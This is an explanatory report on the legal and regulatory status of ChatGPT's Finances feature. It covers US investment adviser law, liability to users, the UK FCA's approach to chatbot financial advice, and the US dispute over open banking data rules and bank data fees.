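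OpenAI mostly describes the investment side of Finances as information, such as a review of a portfolio's allocation. But in its launch material it also offered answers about investment risks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts*, and users will naturally ask what to do about them. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 readily recommended how much to put into shares.

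OpenAI doesn't charge separately for Finances, but the $20 a month that a Plus subscriber pays could count as compensation for advice. Under the 1987 release, a single fee for a bundle of services counts if the bundle includes advice. OpenAI could argue that subscribers pay for a general chatbot and get the finance feature as an extra, but this rule makes that argument weak.

OpenAI opened the feature to free users on 2 October. They pay nothing for it, but an adviser's compensation doesn't have to come from the person who gets the advice. The training company SecuritiesCE gives the example of a firm that advises Coca-Cola's employees on their retirement accounts and bills Coca-Cola. A regulator could say that advertisers play the same role on the Free plan. OpenAI could reply that advertisers, unlike Coca-Cola, are paying for attention rather than advice. Nobody has tested either argument.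 OpenAI's position is probably strongest for people on the ad-free version of the Free plan, but it also sells the feature to Go, Plus and Pro subscribers, so free access alone doesn't take the company outside the definition of an investment adviser.

A company can be in the business of giving investment advice even if that isn't its main activity, so this test is easier to meet than the "significantly engaged" test under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Under the 1987 release, a company is in the business if it presents itself as an adviser, charges an identifiable fee for investment advice, or gives specific investment advice more than rarely. OpenAI avoids presenting ChatGPT as an adviser and charges no separate fee for advice. But it would struggle to show that ChatGPT rarely gives specific advice, because so many people ask it about money.

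### Lowe's newsletters and his telephone hotline

A company that meets all three parts can still avoid the Act through the publisher's exclusion, which covers genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications of "general and regular circulation". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration. His convictions included misappropriating a client's funds and stealing from a bank. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. One newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers and recommended particular shares to buy, sell or hold.

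All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe. Five held that the exclusion covered his newsletters because these were genuine publications that he sold to the general public and didn't time to market events. They wrote that the Act was meant for people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and Lowe's newsletters gave every subscriber the same recommendations. The other three justices thought Lowe was an investment adviser under the Act, but concluded that banning him from publishing would violate his First Amendment right to free speech.

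Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline, which resembles ChatGPT more than his newsletters do. The trial court barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. In the Supreme Court, Lowe didn't dispute that he was barred from running a hotline for people who wanted personalised advice. The decision therefore protects his newsletters for general readers, but not advice he might have given to individual callers.

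### Seeking Alpha's linked accounts

A more recent case, *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc*, involved linked accounts. Victor Marrero (2024), a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed the proposed class action against Seeking Alpha, an investment research website with more than 200,000 paying subscribers. Subscribers can link their brokerage accounts to the site, which then alerts them when the rating of a share they own changes or warns them that a holding is likely to do badly. Two subscribers argued that this made Seeking Alpha an unregistered adviser and asked for their fees back.

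Marrero decided that the linked portfolio only filtered Seeking Alpha's content. Someone who owns shares in an airline gets an alert about that airline's rating, but any other subscriber can look up the same rating. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Seeking Alpha created any article, rating or warning specifically for them.

He contrasted this with Weiss Research, a newsletter company. In 2006, the SEC found that Weiss did not qualify for the exclusion. Weiss communicated individually with subscribers about investments and, for those who asked, sent trading instructions directly to their brokers.

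The law firm Katten sees the ruling as "some reassurance" for financial publishers with customisable features, but warns them against drifting into regulated advice. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling. Marrero ruled only on the complaint's allegations and allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint. Law360's case-tracking page, *Lingley et al v. Seeking Alpha Inc*, lists no coverage after the dismissal.

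### The same software for everyone, or advice for one person

OpenAI could argue that it is closer to Seeking Alpha than to a human adviser. OpenAI offers the same software to everyone on the same terms, and nobody there studies a user's portfolio. ChatGPT can't trade through Finances, so OpenAI has no control over users' money, a point that mattered in both *Lowe* and the Weiss case. OpenAI also has no known stake in the funds that ChatGPT discusses. If a regulator rejected these arguments, OpenAI could still raise the free speech question, which the majority in *Lowe* didn't need to decide.

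The argument against OpenAI is that ChatGPT uses linked accounts to write new advice for each user, whereas Seeking Alpha used them to select from existing ratings. For example, ChatGPT might tell someone that 40% of their savings is in one company and suggest selling half of those shares before they buy a car next year. That answer would draw on their holdings and a financial memory, and no other user could look it up.

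That is a serious problem for OpenAI, because a publisher must not adapt its advice to individual subscribers' investment needs, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating the Publisher's Exclusion Under the Advisers Act* (2025). OpenAI's marketing makes the problem worse by promoting help that feels "more personal and complete", in launch material that PYMNTS quoted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Plaid to Bring Tailored Financial Guidance to Masses* (2026) described the launch as a move away from generic recommendations.

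The case against OpenAI looks stronger for chat answers about a user's own investments. The dashboard is legally safer because its market update shows public prices for the investments a user owns, much as Seeking Alpha's alerts do. The argument doesn't depend on linking an account, since someone who types their whole portfolio into an ordinary chat can also get a recommendation written only for them.

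### Two questions put through the test

Suppose a Plus subscriber owes $5,000 on a credit card at 27% interest. They have $8,000 in a savings account that pays 4%, and $20,000 in a stock fund that charges 1% a year.

If a user asks how to pay off a credit card, ChatGPT might suggest using $5,000 of their savings, which would avoid about $1,350 a year in card interest and give up $200 in savings interest. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Plaid partner to offer personalised financial advice* used this kind of help as an example at the launch. Although this is personal advice from a paid product, the Advisers Act doesn't apply because no security is involved.

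The user then asks, "Should I sell this fund?" ChatGPT tells them to sell it and buy a similar one that charges 0.1%, which would save $180 a year. That is a recommendation about a particular security, based on the user's own account.

| Part of the test | "How do I pay off my card?" | "Should I sell this fund?" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about securities | No | Yes |
| Compensation | Probably, through the subscription | Probably, through the subscription |
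| In the business | Doesn't matter without a security | Probably |
| Publisher's exclusion | Not needed | Probably doesn't apply |
| **Investment adviser?** | **No** | **Probably, but untested** |

A small change in the facts can change whether either answer counts as investment advice. If the user had only $2,000 in savings, ChatGPT might suggest selling $3,000 of the fund to clear the rest of the card debt, so an answer about debt would include advice to sell a security. For the fund question, ChatGPT could list the fund's fee, the fees of similar funds and the tax that might be due on a sale, and leave the choice to the user. That answer would be much closer to information, but less useful to someone who wanted a recommendation.

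### What OpenAI's disclaimer can and can't do

OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser, a broker-dealer or a fiduciary, and that its answers are "for informational and planning purposes only". The Next Web thought the fiduciary question mattered most at the launch and got the least attention.

OpenAI is right that ChatGPT isn't registered as an investment adviser, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI needs to register. The Investment Advisers Act generally prohibits acting as an investment adviser without registering, so not having registered is no defense. If OpenAI meets the Act's definition of an investment adviser and no exclusion applies, it has a fiduciary duty even if it says it isn't a fiduciary.

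Users can't sign away the Act's protection either, because Section 215 voids any contract term that makes someone waive the Act's requirements. The SEC's 2019 *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* confirmed that an adviser and client can agree on how much the adviser will do, but can't waive the fiduciary duty altogether.

The disclaimer still has some legal value as evidence that OpenAI doesn't present ChatGPT as an adviser, and users would find it harder to claim that OpenAI misled them about the service. It may matter most for workplace retirement plans, which come under a separate law. Under a 1975 regulation, someone who advises on such a plan for a fee is a fiduciary only if several conditions hold, including a mutual understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions. A notice saying users should consult a professional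 makes that understanding harder to prove.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, Caspi, Felber and Gillis doubt that disclaimers do much to protect users when a tool gives personalised and persuasive answers.

### Why robo-advisers register

Software that gives investment advice is not exempt from the regulations that apply to human advisers. Robo-advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront follow the same regulations. They typically ask customers about their goals and risk tolerance, then use fairly simple formulas to build a portfolio. A current SEC rule for internet-based advisers describes their service as investment advice that software generates from personal information the client supplies. That description fits a ChatGPT answer about someone's own portfolio rather well.

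Unlike ChatGPT, robo-advisers call themselves advisers, and most also manage the customer's money. But the Investment Advisers Act also covers people who only give advice, so being unable to trade doesn't by itself exempt ChatGPT.

Caspi and colleagues, writing in the period of GPT-4, thought general chatbots would be harder to regulate, partly because nobody designed them for financial advice and no company was clearly responsible for what they told people. Finances has weakened that argument, because OpenAI built it for questions about money and runs it under its own name. The Cato Institute's *AI Will Revolutionise Financial Advice* also calls robo-adviser regulation a poor fit for language models. That may be a good reason for the SEC or Congress to change the rules, but the existing rules apply until they do.

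If OpenAI had to register, it would have to disclose its conflicts of interest, keep records of its advice and submit to inspections. The duty of care would probably be the hardest requirement to meet. An adviser has to consider the client's objectives, needs and tolerance for risk before recommending an investment, and ChatGPT may have data from only one linked account. It would need to ask the user for the missing information or decline to make a recommendation.

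The law already applies to ChatGPT's advice when a registered professional passes it on to a client. The law firm Debevoise warns registered firms that there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence. If an adviser copies ChatGPT's recommendation to sell a fund without checking that it suits the client, the adviser may breach the duty of care. If the client got that recommendation directly from ChatGPT, it is unclear whether anyone would owe them that duty.

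### What regulators have done in 2025 and 2026

Most of the SEC's statements about AI concern firms it already regulates. In January, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported that SEC officials had discussed whether advisers may use AI to help vote clients' shares. In October, Brian Daly, the head of the SEC's investment management division, told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI?* explains that the AI task force the SEC set up in August 2025 is mainly for the agency's own work.

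In February 2026, Daly listed "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" among the questions that regulators might ask about an AI model, according to JD Supra. He didn't answer it. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, spoke about AI on 4 March, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). He described the agency's mandate as technology neutral and said that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*. His remarks suggest that a chatbot such as ChatGPT gets no special exemption, but they don't settle how the definition of an investment adviser applies to one.

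The SEC also dropped a proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest arising from their use of AI. Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* (2025) describes the withdrawal as a shift from preventing conflicts to encouraging innovation. The rule would have covered OpenAI only if OpenAI were already a broker or adviser.

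On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked Atkins when an AI agent or its developer would have to register. They wrote that AI firms had operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" and requested a reply by 31 July. Their letter was about agents that place trades, which Robinhood had begun to offer in May, according to Cohen. Even a full reply might therefore cover little that applies to a read-only product like Finances.

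#### FINRA, the states and the CFPB

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees its member brokerage firms. In June 2024 it told them that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI, as Debevoise notes. A broker who gets a recommendation from ChatGPT must still make sure it is in the customer's best interest. FINRA does not have this authority over companies that aren't members.

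State securities regulators could act without waiting for the SEC. State definitions of an investment adviser tend to follow the federal one, which is why the Seeking Alpha case depended on the federal Act even though the plaintiffs sued under state law. No state is known to have brought a case over Finances, and New York has so far only asked questions in its inquiry into AI agents.

Some states have passed disclosure rules instead. In Utah, people in certain licensed occupations must disclose their use of generative AI at the start of high-risk interactions, including ones about finance, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI Chatbots*. Such a rule helps clients who might think a human wrote their advice, but it does little for ChatGPT users, who already know they are talking to an AI.

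The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) may have the most relevant powers over the budgeting and debt advice that the Advisers Act doesn't cover. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, and the services it covers include advice on individual financial matters and help with managing debt. Dodd-Frank also exempts publishers, but the exemption doesn't extend to recommendations tailored to a particular consumer. The CFPB could therefore argue that the law covers ChatGPT's answer about the credit card. The bureau has announced no action over Finances, and its best-known report on chatbots, from 2023, was about those run by banks.

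The FTC can also act against deceptive claims. In early 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. A similar case against OpenAI would be harder because of its disclaimer. Still, Shannon Reid of Osaic exaggerated when she called ChatGPT "totally unregulated", although it is not subject to the specific duties of a registered adviser.

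### What a harmed user could claim

Suppose ChatGPT advises a Plus subscriber to move $20,000 from a fund into one company's shares, which then fall by half. The subscriber has lost $10,000 and would most likely bring a claim against OpenAI, which runs the product and collects the subscription fee.

Even if the Advisers Act applied to ChatGPT, a user who lost money on its advice could recover little under the Act. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and get back what they paid, but can't sue under it for damages. A user who paid $240 for a year of Plus and lost $10,000 could therefore recover at most $240. A free user would have no fee to recover. The SEC can seek penalties and sometimes returns money to investors, but users can't make it bring a case.

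To recover the loss itself, the user would probably need a claim under state law.

| Possible claim | Against whom | What the user might recover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an unlawful advisory contract | OpenAI | Subscription fees | Proving that OpenAI is an adviser |
| Negligence or misrepresentation | OpenAI | Investment losses | Showing a duty of care and reasonable reliance |
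| Deceptive business practices | OpenAI | Depends on the state | OpenAI's warnings |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | A human adviser who passed on the advice | Investment losses | Showing that the adviser failed to check it |

Negligence claims are difficult because many states limit them when someone has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI would also argue that the user ignored its advice to consult a professional and made the trade themselves. A fall in the share price wouldn't prove the advice was careless, since good advice can lose money. But advising someone to put all their investments into one company is hard to defend, because it contradicts the basic principle of diversification.

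OpenAI's terms create further obstacles. They send most disputes to arbitration, and the version in force in 2025 limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. That is $240 for a Plus subscriber and $2,400 for someone on the $200-a-month Pro plan. A judge or arbitrator might refuse to enforce the limit in some cases, such as fraud, but few people would pay a lawyer to challenge it over a $10,000 loss.

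If the underlying data was wrong, the user might have a claim against the company that supplied it. For example, someone who makes a bad decision because of an error in their credit report may have a claim against Experian under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It would be harder to hold Plaid responsible for a missing transaction, since OpenAI warns users that banks don't always supply complete data.

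The best evidence would be the conversation, which shows what the user asked and what ChatGPT recommended. Deleting old chats protects a user's privacy, but someone who makes a large financial decision on ChatGPT's advice has good reason to save a copy of that chat first.

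## Expansion abroad and the British regulator's approach

As of early December 2026, Finances worked only in the United States, though Ethan Bloch has said OpenAI is working on more markets. To launch in another country, OpenAI would need a lawful way to get bank data, privacy terms that meet local law, and a position on whether ChatGPT's recommendations count as regulated advice. Britain is a useful test case because its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), spent much of 2026 considering how to treat chatbots that people ask about money.

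### Bank data and privacy in Britain

Getting the data may be the easiest part of launching in Britain. Since 2018, British law has required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment accounts if the customer agrees, a system known as open banking. Plaid has a British subsidiary with the necessary licence, so OpenAI could use the same supplier as in the US. OpenAI might also have to register with the FCA or act as Plaid's agent, because it would be the company showing customers their combined accounts.

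British users would probably get a more limited version of Finances. Open banking covers current accounts, credit cards and some savings accounts, but not most pensions, investments or mortgages. The spending charts would work, but the portfolio and net worth widgets would show little unless OpenAI found another source of data. Apps must also ask customers to reconfirm their consent every 90 days, while several big US banks ask only once a year.

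The privacy terms would need more work. OpenAI's US policy seems to allow training on synced data unless the user opts out. Under the British payment rules, a company licensed to collect account data may use it only for the service the customer explicitly requested. A request for a spending chart doesn't clearly cover model training. How far that limit would bind OpenAI depends partly on whether OpenAI or Plaid held the licence.

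Britain's general data protection law would apply in either case. OpenAI would need a legal basis for each use of the data, and a stronger basis for payments that reveal someone's health, religion or union membership. It would almost certainly have to complete a written risk assessment before launching. Britain adopted its open banking rules while it was still an EU member, so the basic requirements for an EU launch would be similar.

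### When a recommendation becomes regulated advice

The rules on financial advice are harder to plan for. In Britain, a firm needs FCA authorisation to give regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Mills (2026) explains this in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance that the FCA's board commissioned. Guidance gives someone information or narrows down their options without recommending one. A newer category between the two, targeted support, lets authorised firms make recommendations about pensions and investments to groups of people with similar characteristics.

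Suppose a 35-year-old with £15,000 in a savings account asks what to do with it.

| Answer | Status in Britain |
|---|---|
| An explanation of how investment funds work and what they cost | Guidance, which needs no authorisation |
| "People in your position should consider investing some of their savings" | Targeted support, if it comes from a firm with permission |
| "Move £10,000 into this fund" | Regulated advice, if it comes from an adviser |
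| "Move £10,000 into this fund", from a general chatbot | Outside the FCA's remit, according to the FCA |

If the fund turns out to be unsuitable and the person loses £4,000, their options for compensation depend on who recommended it. A client of an authorised adviser can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. If the adviser has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. Someone who followed a general chatbot's recommendation has neither option. They could try a claim under consumer protection law, but Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission report that found the law's effectiveness can depend on the context.

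It is unclear whether Finances would come within the FCA's remit. The FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit but says tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). ChatGPT is a general chatbot, but OpenAI built Finances for questions about money and gave it access to users' accounts. OpenAI could describe Finances as one feature of a general product, though the FCA could reply that a recommendation based on linked accounts is exactly what an adviser provides.

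OpenAI could avoid the problem by limiting ChatGPT to explaining options, or by having an authorised firm supply the recommendations. Restricting it to everyday budgeting would help less than in the US, because Britain regulates debt counselling and mortgage advice as well as investment advice. American investment adviser law doesn't cover a plan to pay off a credit card. Mills notes that the uncertainty about chatbots extends to debt, mortgages, pensions and savings.

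### How Britons use AI for money

Mills, an FCA executive director who was about to leave, published the review on 6 July. The research company Yonder Consulting had surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,026 UK adults for it. The FCA also held eight focus groups in London and Leeds, which helped shape the questions.

Two-thirds of adults used AI, but only 16% of those who had done a financial task used it for financial services, mostly to get information or suggestions. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Among AI users, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly and 71% trusted it to give useful guidance, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information and 21% to handle personal information responsibly.

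The survey also gives a rough idea of British demand for something like Finances. Some 36% of adults said they would definitely or probably use AI that reviewed their documents, data and accounts and made recommendations, but only 13% were willing to give AI tools real-time access to their financial information. (Mills at one point attributes the 13% to people who already use AI for finance, but his chart gives it for all adults and puts existing users at 36%.) At most, then, about a third of the people interested in such a tool would give it that access. People often misjudge what they would do with a product they haven't tried, so both figures could change after a launch.

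Many people also didn't realise what protection they would lose. When given a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool advised on investments, only 40% recognised that there was no formal route to recourse, EconoTimes reports. Debt advice and consumer support organisations told Mills that their advisers had to guide people back to safer options after a chatbot gave them incorrect information.

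### Why Mills would keep the existing rules

Mills recommends adapting the current framework instead of replacing it. British financial regulation depends mainly on what a firm does, so a bank that uses AI to give advice faces the same tests as one that uses human advisers. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. It is easier to apply to new technology because it doesn't prescribe every step. The review received 140 written submissions, and Mills reports that respondents wanted clarity about the existing system, not changes to it.

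He also says that more than 20 frontier models have come out since he started work in late 2025, and that a detailed rule written for the first of them could already be out of date.

These arguments are reasonable, though Mills helped build the Consumer Duty and regulated firms have already paid to comply with it. The arguments are much stronger for banks than for OpenAI, because the Consumer Duty applies to firms the FCA regulates. Its flexibility doesn't help someone who gets bad advice from a company outside the FCA's remit.

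Mills recognises this gap. He describes five stages of AI use, from a tool that a person operates to a system that acts while a person watches. At the middle stage, which fairly describes Finances, AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the person decides. Mills expects that personalised recommendations will start to resemble regulated activity at this stage but may remain outside the rules.

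He therefore suggested that the FCA review general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The FCA would examine how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the advice rules apply to a conversation. It could then change its guidance, ask the government to extend the rules, or leave things as they are. It can't extend the rules alone, because the Treasury decides which activities need authorisation.

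### The FCA's response in October

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response on 19 October in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work, but doesn't name the seventh. Rusu said AI could widen access to financial help but also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*).

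Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate. She set no deadline, and the FCA has little power to require disclaimers from companies it doesn't regulate. Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, confirmed that the regulator would not call for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Mills's longer-term suggestion that the FCA seek new powers.

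The FCA had evidence that some people wrongly believe AI-generated financial information is regulated. In July it surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. EconoTimes reports that 44% of younger respondents held the mistaken belief about regulation, while Grice gives 40% for young investors, who may be a different group.

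A disclaimer could correct that belief if it stated that people can't take a complaint about ChatGPT's advice to the ombudsman, though it still wouldn't compensate anyone for a loss. OpenAI's current disclaimer was written for US users and wouldn't explain what protection a British user was giving up.

Most of the FCA's other work concerns firms it already regulates. Along with the speech, it published examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements. In November it followed these with a statement on AI agents that warned firms to communicate transparently (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*).

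### Experian's app in ChatGPT

British users can already see some of their own financial data in ChatGPT. On 20 August, Experian (2026) upgraded its UK ChatGPT app to show users their credit score, its history and the factors behind it. The first version, launched in March, gave only anonymised averages for comparison. Users now tag @Experian in a chat and sign in to their Experian account. The app shows a score out of 1,250 and a table comparing current account offers, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score* (2026).

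Experian promoted the upgrade with a finding that 62% of regular ChatGPT users turn to AI tools to help reach their financial goals. That is much higher than Yonder's 16%, mainly because Experian surveyed only people who already used ChatGPT, and partly because its question was broader.

The app reportedly shows users their credit score without passing it to ChatGPT's model, but this is unconfirmed. Crowdfund Insider's *Experian Enables UK Users to Check Personal Credit Scores Directly in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the score as appearing in a dedicated part of the app. That is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since an app can display a number and also pass it to the model. Keeping the score from the model is technically possible, because OpenAI lets developers send some data only to the panel on the user's screen. Even then, the score might pass through OpenAI's systems on the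 way.

In the US, ChatGPT receives the user's credit report and score and can answer questions about them. If the British app does withhold the score from the model, ChatGPT can explain credit scores in general but not comment on the user's own. Conversations would then contain less personal data, unless the user typed in the score to ask about it.

The app shows another way for OpenAI to expand abroad, by letting regulated companies bring their services into ChatGPT. Mills warns that such arrangements can make it hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake. If the score is wrong, the user can complain to Experian, which the FCA regulates, but the ombudsman probably can't help if ChatGPT misinterprets a correct score and the user applies for the wrong loan.

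### Whether the FCA should wait

Supporters and critics of the FCA's approach largely agree that AI is developing faster than regulators can write rules, a point the regulator's chief executive made in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). The FCA prefers broad principles to detailed rules because principles let firms adapt as technology changes, and it believes this is the best way to support British growth and competitiveness.

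The regulator's patience also benefits consumers. Only about 9% of UK adults get regulated financial advice in a given year, and requiring every chatbot that discusses pensions to get authorisation could leave many of the rest to rely on web searches. Wealth and advice firms would also profit from cheaper advice. They broadly welcomed the review, particularly its ideas for using AI to cut the cost of advice, according to Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026).

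Gareth Fatchett (2026) thinks the FCA may be failing to apply existing law. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, written for Professional Adviser, he describes asking several widely available AI models for specific financial advice to test the regulator's position that their users aren't receiving regulated advice. He accepts that there are "genuine legal complications", but if a chatbot's personal recommendation already meets the legal definition of advice, the FCA could act without new legislation.

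Brinsa (2026), in *Advice Without an Adviser*, argues that people are coming to trust AI tools faster than anyone can regulate them. He says eleven million British adults are prepared to hand financial decisions to AI. This overstates the evidence, because the figure is based on the 20% of respondents in Yonder's survey who said they would definitely or probably use a hypothetical autonomous tool. His point about protection is sounder, since people already act on chatbots' advice without a duty of care or a complaints process.

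Most regulated firms that responded to the review worried about unequal competition, because a chatbot can give personal recommendations that they would need permission to give. They have an obvious commercial interest, but the difference in rules is real. Mills also warns that referral fees and paid placement could become established in chatbots before regulators catch up, when companies would already have revenue to defend.

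The FCA's patience is easier to justify when ChatGPT answers general questions than when it draws on linked accounts. Explaining how a pension works is useful and fairly low-risk, while a recommendation based on someone's own balances looks much more like regulated advice. OpenAI hasn't launched Finances in Britain, so the FCA can still decide how to treat such recommendations before British users start relying on them.

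## Who controls access to bank data and what it costs

In 2024 the United States adopted a rule similar to Britain's open banking law, but a court has barred the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from enforcing it. For now, Finances depends largely on private agreements between Plaid and the banks, and the largest US bank charges Plaid for access.

### Section 1033 and the 2024 rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give consumers, on request, the information they hold about the products those consumers use. Congress left most of the details to the CFPB. The CFPB called the law's text "quite sparse" in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), because it doesn't specify exactly who can request data for a consumer or who pays for supplying it.

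The CFPB's October 2024 rule would require banks to share data free of charge with customers and any company a customer authorised. The CFPB's *Executive Summary of the Personal Financial Data Rights Rule* (2024) lists the data: balances, upcoming bills, account terms, contact details, the numbers needed to make a payment, and past transactions, for which 24 months is enough. A bank could refuse a company access because of a specific risk, but not simply because the company was a competitor. Banks and credit unions with assets of $850 million or less were exempt.

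This would fix some of the gaps in Finances. Capital One supplies only 90 days of transactions, which would probably break the rule. But the rule covers only credit cards, everyday accounts such as current and savings accounts, and some payment services. It leaves out mortgages and student loans, and probably most investment accounts, so banks could still withhold much of the data that the net worth and portfolio widgets use.

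### How the rule ended up on hold

A Kentucky bank and two banking trade groups sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. After the change of president in 2025, the CFPB asked the court to strike down the rule. In July it instead asked the court to pause the case while it wrote a replacement. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group for companies that rely on bank data, joined the case to defend the rule.

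On 29 October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the court concluded that the CFPB had probably exceeded its authority by requiring banks to share data with outside companies, and had probably failed to consider how the rule's provisions would together affect data security. The court described both sides' arguments about the ban on fees but made no separate finding on it.

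According to Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*, the CFPB then planned to issue a replacement without the usual public comment period because it expected to run out of money by the end of the year. It dropped that plan in January after credit unions warned that such a quick rewrite could cause confusion, according to CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026).

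The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The review normally takes up to 90 days but can take longer. In October the proposal was still under review and its text was not public, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands*, a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing technology to banks. The 90 days ended in early November, and as of early December the proposal was not known to have been published. Appeals against the Kentucky order have been on hold since 30 March.

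A published proposal would only start a public comment period, and the final rule could also end up in court. Experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on what the CFPB decides about fees (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

#### Whether states could step in

The 2024 rule remains in the federal code. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the injunction names only the CFPB, so state officials might argue that they can enforce the rule. That argument looks weak, because a state would struggle to punish a bank for missing a suspended deadline. The court also wrote that it was postponing the rule's effective date, and the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page says that the court stayed the compliance dates.

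States could pass their own laws instead. Two matching bills in New York would ban fees, cover every consumer financial product and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee in October. If one passed, banks could argue that federal banking law overrides the ban on fees.

### The argument over fees

Banks argue that secure data connections are expensive to build and run, and that the companies using them should pay a share. In the Kentucky case, they argued that Congress never authorised the CFPB to make them provide this service to other businesses for free. They also objected that the rule was risky because it would make them share sensitive payment details and give them few grounds to refuse.

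The Financial Technology Association replied that Section 1033 requires banks to make the data available and does not provide for a fee. It also relied on the CFPB's 2024 reasoning that banks have an "incentive to restrict third party data access through fees". A bank with its own budgeting tools could use a high fee to weaken a rival app. The CFPB had asked for a workable definition of a "reasonable" fee but concluded nobody had offered one.

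Data companies and apps also say that the data belongs to the customer. That is a good reason to let the customer decide who sees it, but it doesn't settle who should pay to deliver it. Section 1033 creates a right of access and doesn't mention ownership.

Plaid can't buy a Chase customer's transactions from Citibank, so banks don't compete to sell the same data as they would in a normal market. If Chase charges too much, the customer's main options are to change banks or go without the app. Some supporters of fees still told the CFPB that the market should set the price, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025). A fee capped at the cost of supplying the data would address the banks' complaint about expense without letting them price out competitors. The CFPB asked about a cap in 2025. By June 2026, it reportedly planned to let banks charge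 only after they had answered a certain number of requests for free.

### What JPMorgan Chase charges Plaid

In July 2025, without waiting for a new rule, JPMorgan Chase sent data aggregators price lists with charges totaling hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). Prices were higher for companies that used the data for payments. CNBC estimated that Plaid alone might have had to pay $300 million a year, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s data-sharing deal with Plaid legitimizes fee model*. An executive at the payments company Stripe called the fees "extortionate" in a letter to the CFPB, Banking Dive reported.

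In September, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for customer data under a renewed agreement that includes a pricing structure (JPMorganChase, 2025). Both companies confirmed the fees but not the amount, according to Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025). EMARKETER thought Plaid was unlikely to have accepted the original price. By November, JPMorgan had also reached paid agreements with the aggregators Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase reaches paid data access agreements with aggregators*. The prices of those deals are not public either.

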